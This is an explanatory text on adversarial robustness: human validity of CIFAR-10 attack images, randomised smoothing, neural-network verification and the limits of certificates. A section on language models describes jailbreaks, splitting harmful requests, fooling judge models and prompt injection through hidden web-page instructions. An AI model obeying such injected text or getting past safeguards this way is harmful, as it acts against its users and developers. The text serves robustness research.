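In a second, more careful count, the team called an altered image valid if at least two of the four raters gave the original label, or if one gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images (7.3% of the test set) were invalid. In 39% of the invalid images, most raters made the same mistake as the network, such as seeing a dog in an image labeled "horse". The rest showed no clear object.

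Excluding the 727 invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%, but the higher figure may overstate its robustness. AutoAttack returns only one altered version of each image, and a different change within the same budget might fool the network while leaving the object recognizable. To justify excluding an image, the team would have to show that every adversarial example within the budget is invalid, which is much harder than showing that one is.

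The study is also small. All three people who judged the images belonged to the team and knew the dataset, and the images were made to fool a single network. CIFAR-10 images are only 32 pixels wide, so the share of invalid images may well differ for larger photographs. Still, the result challenges the usual reason for choosing 8/255, because a network scoring 100% at that budget would have to give the original label, such as "horse", even where people see a dog.

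The same problem can affect training. Bartoldson and colleagues show an image of a horse that looked like a mix of horse and dog after the ten-step PGD attack used in adversarial training. A network trained on such an image learns a label that people might reject. Invalid images may also become more common in tests as networks improve. The team cites earlier work which found that attacks on robust networks fool people more easily than attacks on ordinary ones.

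### Language models

All of these difficulties are worse for large language models, which write text in reply to a prompt. An image classifier chooses from a fixed list of answers and each test image has a label, whereas a language model can write almost anything. Developers want it never to produce certain kinds of harmful content, and a prompt that gets it to do so is called a jailbreak.

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position*, a paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning, that research on such attacks has become harder to define, carry out and evaluate. Their colleagues include Carlini and Tramèr, who had broken many of the image defences described above.

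Researchers have not agreed on a perturbation set for language models. An ℓp budget makes sense for images because the right answer depends on the image, and replacing a cat with a dog would change that answer. A harmful answer is unwanted whatever the prompt was, so there is no original input to stay close to. Researchers therefore usually allow any prompt, and some also allow the attacker to retrain the model. Yet some successful attacks prove very little, such as getting the model to repeat a harmful passage that the user typed himself.

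An attack's success is also hard to measure. Early studies searched the model's reply for certain phrases. Testers now commonly use another language model to judge whether a reply is harmful, but its verdicts don't always match people's, and attackers may be able to fool it too. Many tests count any reply that is not a refusal as a success for the attacker, even if it contains nothing dangerous. If a defence filters replies with a model similar to the judge, both may miss the same harmful replies, and the defence then gets a nearly perfect score. A model that refused every request would also look perfectly safe, so testers have to measure how useful a defended model remains, and they have no single test set for that.

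Automatic searches for attacks are weaker on language models than on image classifiers. Gradients help less because a program cannot change words and symbols by tiny amounts, as it can the brightness of a pixel. According to Rando and colleagues, people still find better attacks by hand than programs do. A failed automatic attack is therefore even weaker evidence of safety for a language model than for an image classifier. Rando and colleagues also note that the original evaluations of some language-model defences overestimated their robustness. Outsiders may be unable to repeat a test because companies change their models without announcing it.

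These problems are more severe for some attacks than others. In a prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page, to make it take an action its user did not ask for. A tester can check whether the model took that action, such as sending a forbidden email, without having to define harm, but the possible hidden instructions are still unlimited.

Rando and colleagues discuss four views more hopeful than their own. One is that the work has become messier because researchers have finally turned from toy problems to real ones. This is close to what Gilmer and colleagues had asked for. Rando and colleagues accept that messy demonstrations are worthwhile when the danger is clear and immediate, but they think scientific progress needs narrow problems with exact definitions, like those that ℓp budgets provided for images.

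The same dangerous knowledge can take many forms, and an attacker can split a harmful request into several harmless-looking questions. This is a difficulty for the view that jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than image attacks because the model only has to avoid certain outputs and never has to decide whether a picture shows a cat.

Some companies layer their safeguards and keep parts of them secret to make failures rare. Rando and colleagues agree that this protects users, but it also makes independent testing harder. They compare it to earlier cases in which keeping researchers out led to serious security failures.

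Newer models seem harder to attack than older ones. Rando and colleagues think this may be true of typical attacks, but they see little improvement against the strongest. Fewer successful attacks help a company worried about casual misuse, but they matter much less against a determined attacker, who can keep trying until one prompt works.

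## How does randomised smoothing guarantee a prediction?

A guarantee requires a proof, called a certificate, that no perturbation up to a stated size changes the model's prediction, because a failed attack does not show that the prediction is robust. That size is the certificate's radius. Certified accuracy at radius r is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly with a certificate of radius at least r. It is a lower bound on robust accuracy that no stronger attack can reduce.

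Proving properties of a large neural network is hard because few methods can trace every allowed change to the input through millions of weights. Randomised smoothing avoids this difficulty by turning the network into a different classifier that is easier to analyse. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) gave the standard form of the guarantee. At the time, smoothing was the only certified defence shown to work on full-size ImageNet photographs.

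### A vote over noisy copies

Let f be any classifier, called the base classifier. The smoothed classifier g returns the label that f would most often give to noisy copies of the input:

g(x) = the label c with the highest Pr[ f(x + η) = c ], for η ~ N(0, σ²I)

Here η is Gaussian noise, which adds an independent random amount with standard deviation σ to every colour value. Colour values run from 0 (darkest) to 1 (brightest).

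The noise is much larger than the perturbations it protects against. With σ = 0.5, it typically moves a CIFAR-10 image by an ℓ2 distance of about 28. If an attacker shifts the original image by 0.1, the distribution of noisy copies shifts by the same amount, and the old and new distributions still share 92% of their probability. The network may misclassify any particular copy, but the shift can change only a small part of the vote.

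Averaging over the randomness defeated Xie and colleagues' random resizing, but it does not defeat smoothing, because the guarantee is about the average and holds even if the attacker knows that average exactly. The guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier g, not to the base classifier f. Without the vote, a network trained on inputs with random noise added is still easy to attack.

### The worst possible network

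Suppose σ = 0.5 and the network answers "cat" on 90% of noisy copies and "dog" on 10%. An attacker adds a perturbation δ of ℓ2 length r to the image. How far can the share of "cat" answers fall?

The proof uses nothing about the network except the 90%. So imagine an opponent who may design the network as well as the attack, provided that it still answers "cat" on 90% of copies of the original image. He can label 10% of the original cloud "dog", and he wants that region to be as probable as possible after the shift. He should therefore choose the points whose probability rises most. For a noisy copy z, the new probability density divided by the old one is

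exp( (2δ·(z − x) − r²) / 2σ² )

This depends on z only through δ·(z − x), which measures how far z lies from x in the direction of the attack. The opponent's best choice is to label everything beyond a certain distance in that direction "dog" and everything else "cat". The boundary is flat and perpendicular to δ, so each label occupies a half-space. This argument is called the Neyman–Pearson lemma.

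The problem now has only one dimension. Let Φ(t) be the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t, and let Φ⁻¹ be its inverse. For "cat" to have a share of p, the boundary must lie σΦ⁻¹(p) away from x. The attack brings the centre of the cloud closer to the boundary by r, so

lowest possible share = Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ )

This stays above one half, and "cat" keeps its majority, for every r smaller than

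R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

In the example, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and R is 0.64. A shift of 0.2 leaves "cat" with at least 81% of the vote, a shift of 0.4 with at least 68%, and a shift of 0.64 with about half.

For a linear base classifier, the certified radius equals the distance to the decision boundary. In the two-input model from the PGD example, the boundary is at an ℓ2 distance of 0.134 from the input (0.60, 0.40). With σ = 0.1, 91% of noisy copies are classified correctly, and 0.1 × Φ⁻¹(0.91) is 0.134. With σ = 0.5, only 61% are classified correctly, but the radius is the same.

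Nobody can prove a larger radius from p alone, because the half-space network has the same p and changes its answer just beyond R. A particular network may still be robust well beyond its certified radius, and Cohen and colleagues construct classifiers for which the difference between the true and certified radius is unlimited. For instance, suppose the input is a single number, σ = 1, and f returns "B" between −0.61 and 0.61 and "A" everywhere else. At zero, "A" gets 54% of the vote, which gives a radius of only 0.1. But "A" gets its smallest share of the vote at zero, so the smoothed classifier returns "A" for every input.

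Earlier proofs gave smaller radii. According to *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026), Lecuyer and colleagues used differential privacy, which limits how much a result can reveal about any one person's data, and Li and colleagues improved on their result using a measure of the difference between probability distributions. Salman and colleagues later proved the same radius as Cohen and colleagues by showing that Φ⁻¹(p) changes by at most 1/σ per unit of distance.

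### More than two labels

With many labels, the winner does not need a majority. If the winning label has probability p_A and the runner-up p_B,

R = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) )

The reasoning is the same, except that the opponent can lower the winner's share and raise the runner-up's at the same time. With only two labels, p_B = 1 − p_A, and the formula reduces to σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

If "cat" gets 60% of the vote and no other label gets more than 10%, the general formula gives a radius of 0.38 at σ = 0.5, while the two-class formula gives 0.13. Cohen and colleagues nevertheless use the two-class formula, because they observed that most of the remaining votes usually go to a single runner-up. Assuming that all of those votes do so therefore usually reduces the radius only slightly.

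### Certifying one image

Nobody can calculate p exactly for a neural network, so the tester estimates it by sampling:

1. Run the network on 100 noisy copies and choose the most common label.
2. Run it on 100,000 fresh copies and count how many get that label.
3. From the count, compute a lower bound on p that has at most a 0.1% chance of being too high.
4. If the bound is above one half, return the label with radius R = σΦ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise, abstain.

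The second count uses fresh noisy copies because the label may have won the first count partly by chance, and reusing the same copies would tend to overestimate its probability.

| Copies that agree, out of 100,000 | Lower bound on p | Radius with σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.99993 | 1.91 |
| 99,000 | 0.989 | 1.15 |
| 90,000 | 0.897 | 0.63 |
| 60,000 | 0.595 | 0.12 |
| 50,000 | 0.495 | abstain |

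The first row shows the largest radius the method can certify with these settings. If p were below 0.99993, the chance that all 100,000 copies agree would be less than 0.1%, but the sample cannot rule out a p only slightly above 0.99993. More sampling raises the limit slowly, from 1.23 with 1,000 copies to 1.60 with 10,000, 1.91 with 100,000 and 2.17 with a million.

Cohen and colleagues took 15 seconds to certify one CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet image on their graphics card. At that speed, certifying all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images would take about 42 hours. They certified only 500 ImageNet images, so chance alone could easily move their ImageNet results by 2 percentage points.

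A prediction without a certified radius needs a much smaller vote. With 100 copies, an ImageNet prediction took 0.15 seconds. The system was right on 65% of images and abstained on 12%, mostly on images that a larger vote would have misclassified. An attacker who stays inside the certified radius cannot change the winner, but may be able to exploit the small vote by making the result so close that the system abstains.

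### Choosing the noise level

The radius is proportional to σ, but heavier noise also makes the images harder to classify. Cohen and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a standard image network, on ImageNet photographs with three levels of added noise. They added the noise because a network trained only on clean images tends to misclassify noisy copies, so the theorem can certify few of its predictions.

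| σ | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 49% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 57% | 46% | 37% | 29% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.0 | 44% | 38% | 33% | 26% | 19% | 12% |

The column for radius 0 is clean accuracy. The zeros follow from the sampling limit, which is 0.95 for σ = 0.25 and 1.91 for σ = 0.5. (The paper's summary table gives σ = 0.5 for the 19% at radius 2.0, but its full results, like the limit, show that the noise level must have been 1.0.)

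An attacker with an ℓ2 budget of 1.0 could change one colour value from black to full brightness, or 100 values by about 25 levels each. The best of these classifiers keeps the right answer on 37% of the images under every such change. Certified accuracy at a single radius has the same weakness as robust accuracy at a single budget, because the ranking can change with the radius. For example, σ = 0.25 looks best at radius 0.5 but is useless at 1.0.

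### From ℓ2 to ℓ∞

An attacker who changes each of an image's d colour values by at most ε moves the image an ℓ2 distance of at most ε√d. An ℓ2 radius of R therefore guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of R/√d. For a CIFAR-10 image, √d is about 55, so the largest radius in the table of votes, 1.91, guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of 8.8/255. For a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, √d is about 388, and the same ℓ2 radius guarantees 1.3/255.

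Randomised smoothing can barely certify the usual CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, and only for a few images. Covering that budget requires an ℓ2 radius of 1.74, and the best certified accuracy that Cohen and colleagues report is only 14% at a radius of 1.5. The leading adversarially trained network has a robust accuracy of 73.71% at 8/255 under AutoAttack. Certified accuracy is a lower bound on true robust accuracy and accuracy under attack is an upper bound, so the real difference in robustness may be smaller than it looks.

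For the usual ImageNet budget of 4/255, the tester would need noise with a standard deviation σ of at least 1.6, even if all 100,000 copies agreed. That is larger than the whole range from black to full brightness.

Noise of another shape is unlikely to do much better, according to three papers from 2020. *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick and colleagues, 2020) proves that any noise that guarantees a fixed ℓ∞ radius must have a standard deviation that grows in proportion to √d on 99% of the pixels. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (2020) finds that Gaussian noise already has essentially the best possible dependence on dimension. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020) finds that the largest ℓ∞ radius any noise can guarantee is of order 1/√d.

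These results rest on assumptions that leave some room for stronger certificates. Blum and colleagues require the noise to work for every possible base classifier, including the half-space built by the imaginary opponent. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* assumes that the certificate uses only the probability of the right answer under noise, so a tester who measures more about the network might prove more. *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (2023) names two attempts to get round the limit, one by reducing the dimension of the images and the other by also sampling from a second noise distribution, but adds that there has been little such work.

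Larger images can also tolerate more noise. Cohen and colleagues point out that averaging each 2 × 2 block of pixels halves the noise, so doubling an image's width and height allows twice the σ and gives twice the ℓ2 radius. Since √d doubles too, the ℓ∞ radius stays the same, and enlarging an image does not by itself make a fixed ℓ∞ budget harder to certify. Certification becomes harder when the classifier needs the fine detail that averaging removes. This may be the case on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes and where clean accuracy fell to 44% at σ = 1.0.

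### Removing the noise first

Because the theorem assumes nothing about f, the base classifier can consist of a model that removes noise followed by an ordinary network that classifies the cleaned image. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022) uses existing models for both. A diffusion model removes the noise, and on ImageNet the classifier is BEiT, a large transformer with 88.6% accuracy on ordinary photographs.

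*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) tested this combination with labelled radii. The table gives the combination's certified accuracy on ImageNet and, in brackets, the gain in percentage points over Cohen and colleagues' network at the same σ.

| σ | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 74.4% (+17) | 64.4% (+18) | 52.4% (+15) | 34.8% (+6) | 0% |
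| 1.0 | 56.0% (+12) | 47.8% (+10) | 37.4% (+4) | 29.4% (+3) | 24.0% (+5) |

The denoiser accounts for only part of this improvement, because BEiT is also a much stronger classifier than ResNet-50. However, Sun and colleagues used 10,000 noisy copies per image instead of 100,000. This lowers the largest radius that can be certified at σ = 0.5 to 1.60, which probably partly explains why the gain at radius 1.5 is small. With less noise, certified accuracy is even higher at small radii. At the smallest radius in its table, *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* reports 71.1% certified accuracy for a system with 82.8% clean accuracy.

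This system's certificate depends only on the vote, so it holds even if the attacker has perfect gradients for the denoiser. PixelDefend also cleaned images before classifying them, but it relied on gradients being hard to compute.

### A noise level for each image

The noise level σ that gives the largest radius varies from image to image, but trying several levels on each image and keeping the best invalidates the proof. An attacker's perturbation could change which σ the system chooses, and the certificate would then apply to a classifier that the system no longer uses.

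Sun and colleagues prove that the noise level σ may vary between images as long as it stays constant throughout each certified region. To guarantee this, they use one smoothed classifier to choose a noise level for the image, such as 0.25, 0.5 or 1.0, and to certify a radius within which that choice stays the same. A second smoothed classifier uses the chosen level to classify the image and certifies its own radius. The final radius is the smaller of the two. Each stage gets half of the permitted error probability. Certifying a CIFAR-10 image took 22.6 seconds on average, compared with 14.1 for ordinary smoothing.

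The paper's abstract reports relative gains of 8.6%, 17.1% and 9.1% over an earlier variable-noise method on ImageNet at radii 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5, which are 4.8, 7.0 and 2.8 percentage points. The new system's certified accuracies at these radii are 60.6%, 48.0% and 33.6%, all slightly worse than with a fixed σ of 0.5. At radius 2.0 its certified accuracy is 17.0%, compared with 0% for σ = 0.5 and 24.0% for σ = 1.0. The system suits a developer who needs one model for attacks of unknown strength, but a developer who knows the attack strength in advance would do better on ImageNet with a fixed σ chosen for it.

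### Cheaper certificates

The simplest way to reduce computation is to take fewer samples. Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* that 100 to 1,000 times fewer are enough, with minimal loss. The formula supports this for ordinary images. With σ = 0.5 and 99% agreement, going from 100,000 samples to 1,000 reduces the radius from 1.15 to 0.99. The reduction is greater for the most stable images, because the largest radius that can be certified falls from 1.91 to 1.23.

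Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, use almost no noisy copies. They run the network once, approximate its response to noise with a straight-line formula, and draw samples from the approximation. They report certification up to 494 times faster on small devices such as a Raspberry Pi, and describe the result as a formal guarantee. But their confidence bound covers only the error from sampling the approximation. A proof about the real network would also need a bound on how far the approximation differs from it. Straight-line approximations are most reliable for small changes, but smoothing noise is large.

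Some systems discard the noisy copies on which the network is unsure before counting votes. Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets*, show that the usual formula can then certify too large a radius. In their smallest example, the input is a single number, σ is 1, and the system keeps only copies below −1, which it labels 0, and above 1, which it labels 1. For an input of −0.1, label 0 gets 57.6% of the votes from the kept copies. The usual formula gives a radius of 0.19, but the prediction changes at zero, only 0.1 away.

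The theorem limits how fast the probability of a fixed event can change, but a label's share of the surviving votes also depends on how many copies survive, which changes as the input moves. Counting discarded copies in the total fixes this. Label 0 then has a probability of 18.4% and label 1 has 13.6%, and the general formula gives a radius of exactly 0.1. Khilji and colleagues also found that labels changed inside the supposedly safe radii of a filter that other researchers had released.

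### Answers that are not labels

A vision-language model generates a text reply to an image and a prompt. It may word the same answer differently for each noisy copy of the image, so no single reply would collect many votes. Seferis and colleagues use a second model, the judge, to sort the replies into groups, such as harmful and harmless, or replies with the same meaning. Smoothing then counts the votes for each group. Noise is added only to the image, so the guarantee doesn't cover changes to the prompt.

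The judge makes mistakes, so the count needs a correction. If the judge is wrong with probability e in either direction, and the lower bound on a group's share of the judged replies is q, the bound on its true share is

p = (q − e) / (1 − 2e)

With q = 90% and e = 5%, p is 94%. The correction raises the bound because random mistakes pull the count towards one half. Seferis and colleagues conclude that a tester who knows only that e is below one half can safely ignore the mistakes.

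That conclusion holds only if the judge's mistakes are equally likely in both directions. Suppose 60% of the replies are harmful, and the judge passes 40% of the harmful ones and all of the harmless ones. It then calls 64% of all replies harmless, so with enough samples the method certifies "harmless" even though most replies are harmful. A judge that an attacker can fool might err in this way. Even a correct certificate covers only the majority verdict. If p is 94%, about one noisy copy in seventeen still produces a harmful reply.

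Other systems predict quantities, and smoothing usually averages these instead of taking a vote. The average can be unrealistic when there are several likely outcomes. If a car at a junction will either turn left at once or wait, the average of the two paths is a path no driver would take. In *Clustered Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Prediction Functions*, Figueiredo, Mathiesen and colleagues (2026) first group the noisy predictions by outcome and then average within each group. Their guarantee is a lower bound, valid for every input within the radius, on the probability that the prediction stays within stated regions, one for each outcome covered.

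## What else can prove robustness, and what does a proof leave open?

Randomised smoothing treats the network as a black box and runs it thousands of times for each certificate. Deterministic methods use the network's weights instead, so their certificates have no sampling error. They calculate bounds on the output scores over every input within the budget, and certify the prediction if the bounds show that the predicted class scores highest for all those inputs.

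Most of these methods are for networks built from the ReLU function, which returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. A network with one input and two ReLUs is enough to compare them:

f(x) = relu(x + 1) − relu(x)

Suppose the network answers "cat" whenever f(x) is below 1.5, the input is x = 0, and the budget is 1. Certifying this answer requires proving that f(x) stays below 1.5 for every x in [−1, 1]. Between −1 and 0, f(x) equals x + 1 and rises from 0 to 1. Above 0, the two terms rise together, and f(x) stays at 1. The true range of f(x) is therefore [0, 1], so the answer is "cat" throughout.

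### Bounding the output

Interval propagation replaces each number in the calculation with a range.

| Quantity | Interval |
|---|---|
| x | [−1, 1] |
| relu(x + 1) | [0, 2] |
| relu(x) | [0, 1] |
| f(x) | [0 − 1, 2 − 0] = [−1, 2] |

The upper limit of 2 combines relu(x + 1) = 2, which requires x = 1, with relu(x) = 0, which requires x to be zero or less. No input meets both conditions, but interval propagation does not track that both terms depend on the same x. The limits are correct but too loose to certify the prediction. Researchers call a method sound if it never certifies a prediction that can change, and complete if it certifies every prediction that cannot change. Interval propagation is sound but not complete.

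Intervals are exact for a single linear layer, where each input appears once. For the two-input model from the PGD example, with a budget of 0.12, they give scores from −0.06 to 0.66, and −0.06 is the true worst case. Intervals get looser in deeper networks, as *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) notes, because each layer ignores more of these dependencies.

Linear relaxation preserves some of the dependence on x by trapping each ReLU between two straight lines. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024) gives the usual rule for a ReLU whose input v lies between a negative limit l and a positive limit u:

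λv ≤ relu(v) ≤ u(v − l) / (u − l)

The slope λ can be anything from 0 to 1. In the example, x + 1 is never negative, so relu(x + 1) equals x + 1. The upper line for relu(x) is (x + 1)/2. Subtracting it from x + 1 shows that f(x) is at least (x + 1)/2, which is never below 0. Subtracting the lower line, λx, shows that f(x) is at most x + 1 − λx. With λ = 1, this upper bound is 1, so the two bounds give the true range, 0 to 1, and prove the prediction robust. With λ = 0, the upper bound is x + 1, which reaches 2, no better than the upper bound from intervals.

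DeepPoly, a well-known method of this kind, chooses the slope that leaves the smallest area between the two lines. Here the slopes 0 and 1 leave equal areas, so the rule does not pick the better one. Choosing better slopes also helps only up to a limit. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (2023) describes a barrier that applies to every method that relaxes each neuron separately. Passing it requires treating several neurons together.

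### Splitting into cases

When the bounds are inconclusive, a verifier can split the problem and bound each part separately, which is called branch and bound. In the example, splitting at x = 0 is enough for a conclusive result. For x ≤ 0, relu(x) is 0 and f(x) is x + 1, which lies between 0 and 1. For x ≥ 0, relu(x) is x and f(x) is exactly 1. The choice of λ no longer matters because each ReLU is a straight line on each side of the split.

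Splitting helps intervals less. On the right-hand side they still give [0, 2], because they don't account for the link between the two terms. On a piece of width w, their upper limit is 1 + w, so the verifier would have to cut the right-hand side into three equal pieces to get below 1.5.

The example has only one ReLU whose input can change sign. Each additional one can double the number of cases, so 20 can give about a million cases and 100 can give about 10³⁰. Bounds that are quick to compute settle many cases before the verifier has split them completely. They can also show which ReLUs have inputs that never change sign, and *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) explains that a verifier can then replace those ReLUs with straight lines, as with relu(x + 1) above. These methods don't remove the worst case, because the exact problem is NP-hard.

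Other exact verifiers pass the whole problem to a general solver for logical constraints or integer programming. They have the same difficulty, but some reduce the number of cases by combining the solver with bounds that are quick to compute.

### Training a network to be provable

For an ordinarily trained network, the incomplete methods can certify only a small percentage of the images that resist attack, according to *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (Mirman, Baader and Vechev, 2021). Certified training changes the network to tighten the bounds. In the simplest version, the developer propagates intervals through the network for each training image, computes the loss from the worst scores those intervals allow, and adjusts the weights to lower that loss.

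The true worst-case loss lies between the loss that an attack finds, which may be too low, and the interval loss, which is usually too high. A method called MTL-IBP mixes the two, as *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) explains:

loss = (1 − α) × PGD loss + α × interval loss

With α = 0 this is adversarial training, and with α = 1 it is pure interval training. SABR, described in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026), computes interval bounds only over a small box that contains an adversarial example. The smaller box makes the training loss less pessimistic, but the final certificate still has to cover the whole budget.

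Mirman and colleagues prove that training cannot remove all the looseness in interval bounds. For any ReLU network that classifies three points on a line, at least one true claim about its robustness has no interval proof. This result concerns claims that reach up to the decision boundary, so it does not rule out proofs at smaller radii. They prove a stronger result for networks with one hidden layer. Such a network can classify nine points at 2, 4, 6, ..., 18, with alternating labels, robustly out to a distance of 0.5, but interval analysis cannot prove this for all nine.

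Researchers usually test certified training on CIFAR-10 at ℓ∞ budgets of 2/255 and 8/255. In 2021, the best certified accuracy Mirman and colleagues could cite was 60.5%, at the smaller budget, while ordinary networks had clean accuracies above 95%. SortNet, whose structure limits how much its output can change, is one of the strongest designs at 8/255. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* notes that SortNet is less competitive at smaller budgets.

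### Networks with a limited slope

A function has Lipschitz constant K if moving its input by a distance r never changes its output by more than K × r. If a network chooses between two labels by the sign of its score, the prediction cannot change within

R = |score| / K

In the two-input model, K is √5 for distances in the ℓ2 norm. The score of 0.30 gives a radius of 0.30/√5 ≈ 0.134, which is the exact distance to the boundary. With more than two labels, the certifier compares the winning score with each of the others and keeps the smallest radius. The calculation needs one run of the network.

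It is hard to find a K that is not far too large. The usual method multiplies the constants of the layers. In f(x) = relu(x + 1) − relu(x), the first layer turns x into the pair (x + 1, x), which stretches distances by √2. The ReLUs don't stretch them further, but the subtraction can stretch them by another factor of √2, so the product is 2. The slope of f is never more than 1, so the true constant is 1. At x = 0, the score is 0.5 below the threshold of 1.5, so the product gives a radius of 0.25 and the true constant gives 0.5. Both radii understate the network's robustness, because it answers "cat" for every x.

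Designers reduce the looseness by using orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect their inputs without changing any lengths. Each layer then has a constant of 1, so the product of the constants is also 1. Keeping the matrices orthogonal during training used to be slow, and most of these networks remained small. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) uses updates that keep the matrices very nearly orthogonal and corrects the accumulated error once per pass through the training data.

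LipNeXt also replaces convolutions, which combine each pixel with its neighbours. The LipNeXt paper proves that, if pixels leaving one edge re-enter at the opposite one, a convolution on a single channel preserves all distances only when it shifts the image, with or without reversing its sign. LipNeXt therefore shifts a quarter of its channels by one position, in four directions, and uses the orthogonal matrices for mixing. Without the shifts, its clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 falls from 85.0% to 62.2%.

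The table shows certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at three ℓ2 radii. BRONet is the best earlier design overall.

| Network | Parameters | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRONet | 68 million | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| BRONet, with synthetic images | 68 million | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
| LipNeXt, with synthetic images | 512 million | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

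Even the largest of these radii, 108/255 in ℓ2, is small. It is below the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5 and guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only about 1.9/255.

Hu and colleagues trained LipNeXt networks with one and two billion parameters on ImageNet, while the earlier networks in their comparison had between 51 and 86 million. The two-billion-parameter network has a certified accuracy of 41.2% at radius 36/255 (about 0.14), and a separately trained version of it has 22.4% at radius 1. The one-billion-parameter network has 40.3% and 21.1%. They claim a gain of 3 points over earlier work at the smaller radius, but their table also lists a BRONet at 40.7%, which reduces the gain to half a point. That BRONet was trained with synthetic images, which LipNeXt did not use here. At radius 1, the gain over earlier work is 8 points.

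Larger networks of this kind may do better. In tests on 400 of the ImageNet classes, quadrupling the width raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%, but going from 64 to 128 layers didn't improve it.

Randomised smoothing is still well ahead on ImageNet. In *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) measured Cohen and colleagues' 2019 ResNet-50 at the smaller radius.

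| System | Radius 0.14 | Radius 1 | Network runs per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet, 51 million parameters | 35.0% | 14.2% | 1 |
| LipNeXt, 2 billion parameters | 41.2% | 22.4% | 1 |
| Smoothed ResNet-50, σ = 0.5 | 56.1% | 37% | 2,000 at radius 0.14, about 100,000 at radius 1 |

In Sun and colleagues' tests, smoothing with a denoiser and a stronger classifier reached 52.4% at radius 1 with the same σ. Hu and colleagues object that smoothing typically allows up to 0.1% of certificates to be false, which they consider too many for critical security uses. Their own certificates have no such allowance and need only one run, which matters for a system that must certify every image it receives.

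### What does a certificate show?

In *Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*, Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in four steps that certificates can give users a false sense of protection.

1. A certificate gives a distance within which the predicted label cannot change. The true label plays no part in the calculation.
2. The prediction may already be wrong, because the model made an ordinary mistake or because an attacker altered the input before the model received it. If the wrong label wins clearly enough, the input still gets a certificate. The radius then describes how stable the error is.
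3. A classifier can even earn certificates while ignoring its input. Suppose it returns the same label for every image, with a probability of 0.75. With σ = 0.5, the smoothing formula gives every image a radius of 0.34.
4. A certificate alone therefore does not show that a prediction is correct or that nobody has attacked the input.

Cullen and colleagues conclude that a user can reliably act only on the absence of a certificate. They expect people who hear the word "guarantee" to neglect other protections, and call the likely result security theatre.

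All four steps are sound, but certified accuracy already accounts for the constant classifier because it counts only correct predictions. On CIFAR-10, whose ten labels are equally common, a constant classifier has a certified accuracy of 10% at every radius, compared with 81.7% for the best LipNeXt model at 36/255. Cullen and colleagues accept that when the true label is known, as in most research papers, the certificate of a correct prediction bounds the distance to an adversarial example. A developer can therefore use certified accuracy to choose a model, and the model's protection does not depend on anyone computing certificates later.

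A deployed system has no true labels to check its predictions against, but a certificate can still show that some attacks did not change the prediction. Suppose an attacker can move an image by at most r, and the system accepts a prediction only if the image it receives has a certified radius of at least r. The original image then lies within that radius, so it has the same predicted label. For example, suppose r is 0.5 and an attacker moves an image by 0.5, to a point 0.2 beyond the decision boundary. The altered image may still have a certificate, but its certified radius is at most 0.2, so the system rejects it.

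At run time, the accepted answer is still the one the unaltered image would have received, provided the attacker kept to the budget and the norm. But that answer may be wrong. Zargarbashi and colleagues report that the smoothed ResNet-50 certified 70.1% of ImageNet images at radius 0.14 but was both certified and correct on only 56.1%, so about one in five certified predictions was wrong without any attack. At radius 0.5, about one in eight was wrong.

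If a system rejects uncertified inputs, an attacker can also try to make it reject an image by shrinking the image's certified radius. Moving an image by r can reduce that radius by r, so only images that start with a radius of at least 2r are sure to keep a radius of at least r. For the LipNeXt trained without synthetic images, an attacker with a budget of 36/255 cannot change the correct answer on 73.2% of CIFAR-10 images. If the system refuses to answer without a certificate at that radius, a correct answer is guaranteed on only 58.8%, the certified accuracy at 72/255.

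Cullen and colleagues also warn that certificates can help attackers by showing them where not to search, and recommend restricting access to the certificates. Restricting access mainly hinders black-box attackers, because anyone with the model's weights can calculate the certificates.

### Proofs about real numbers

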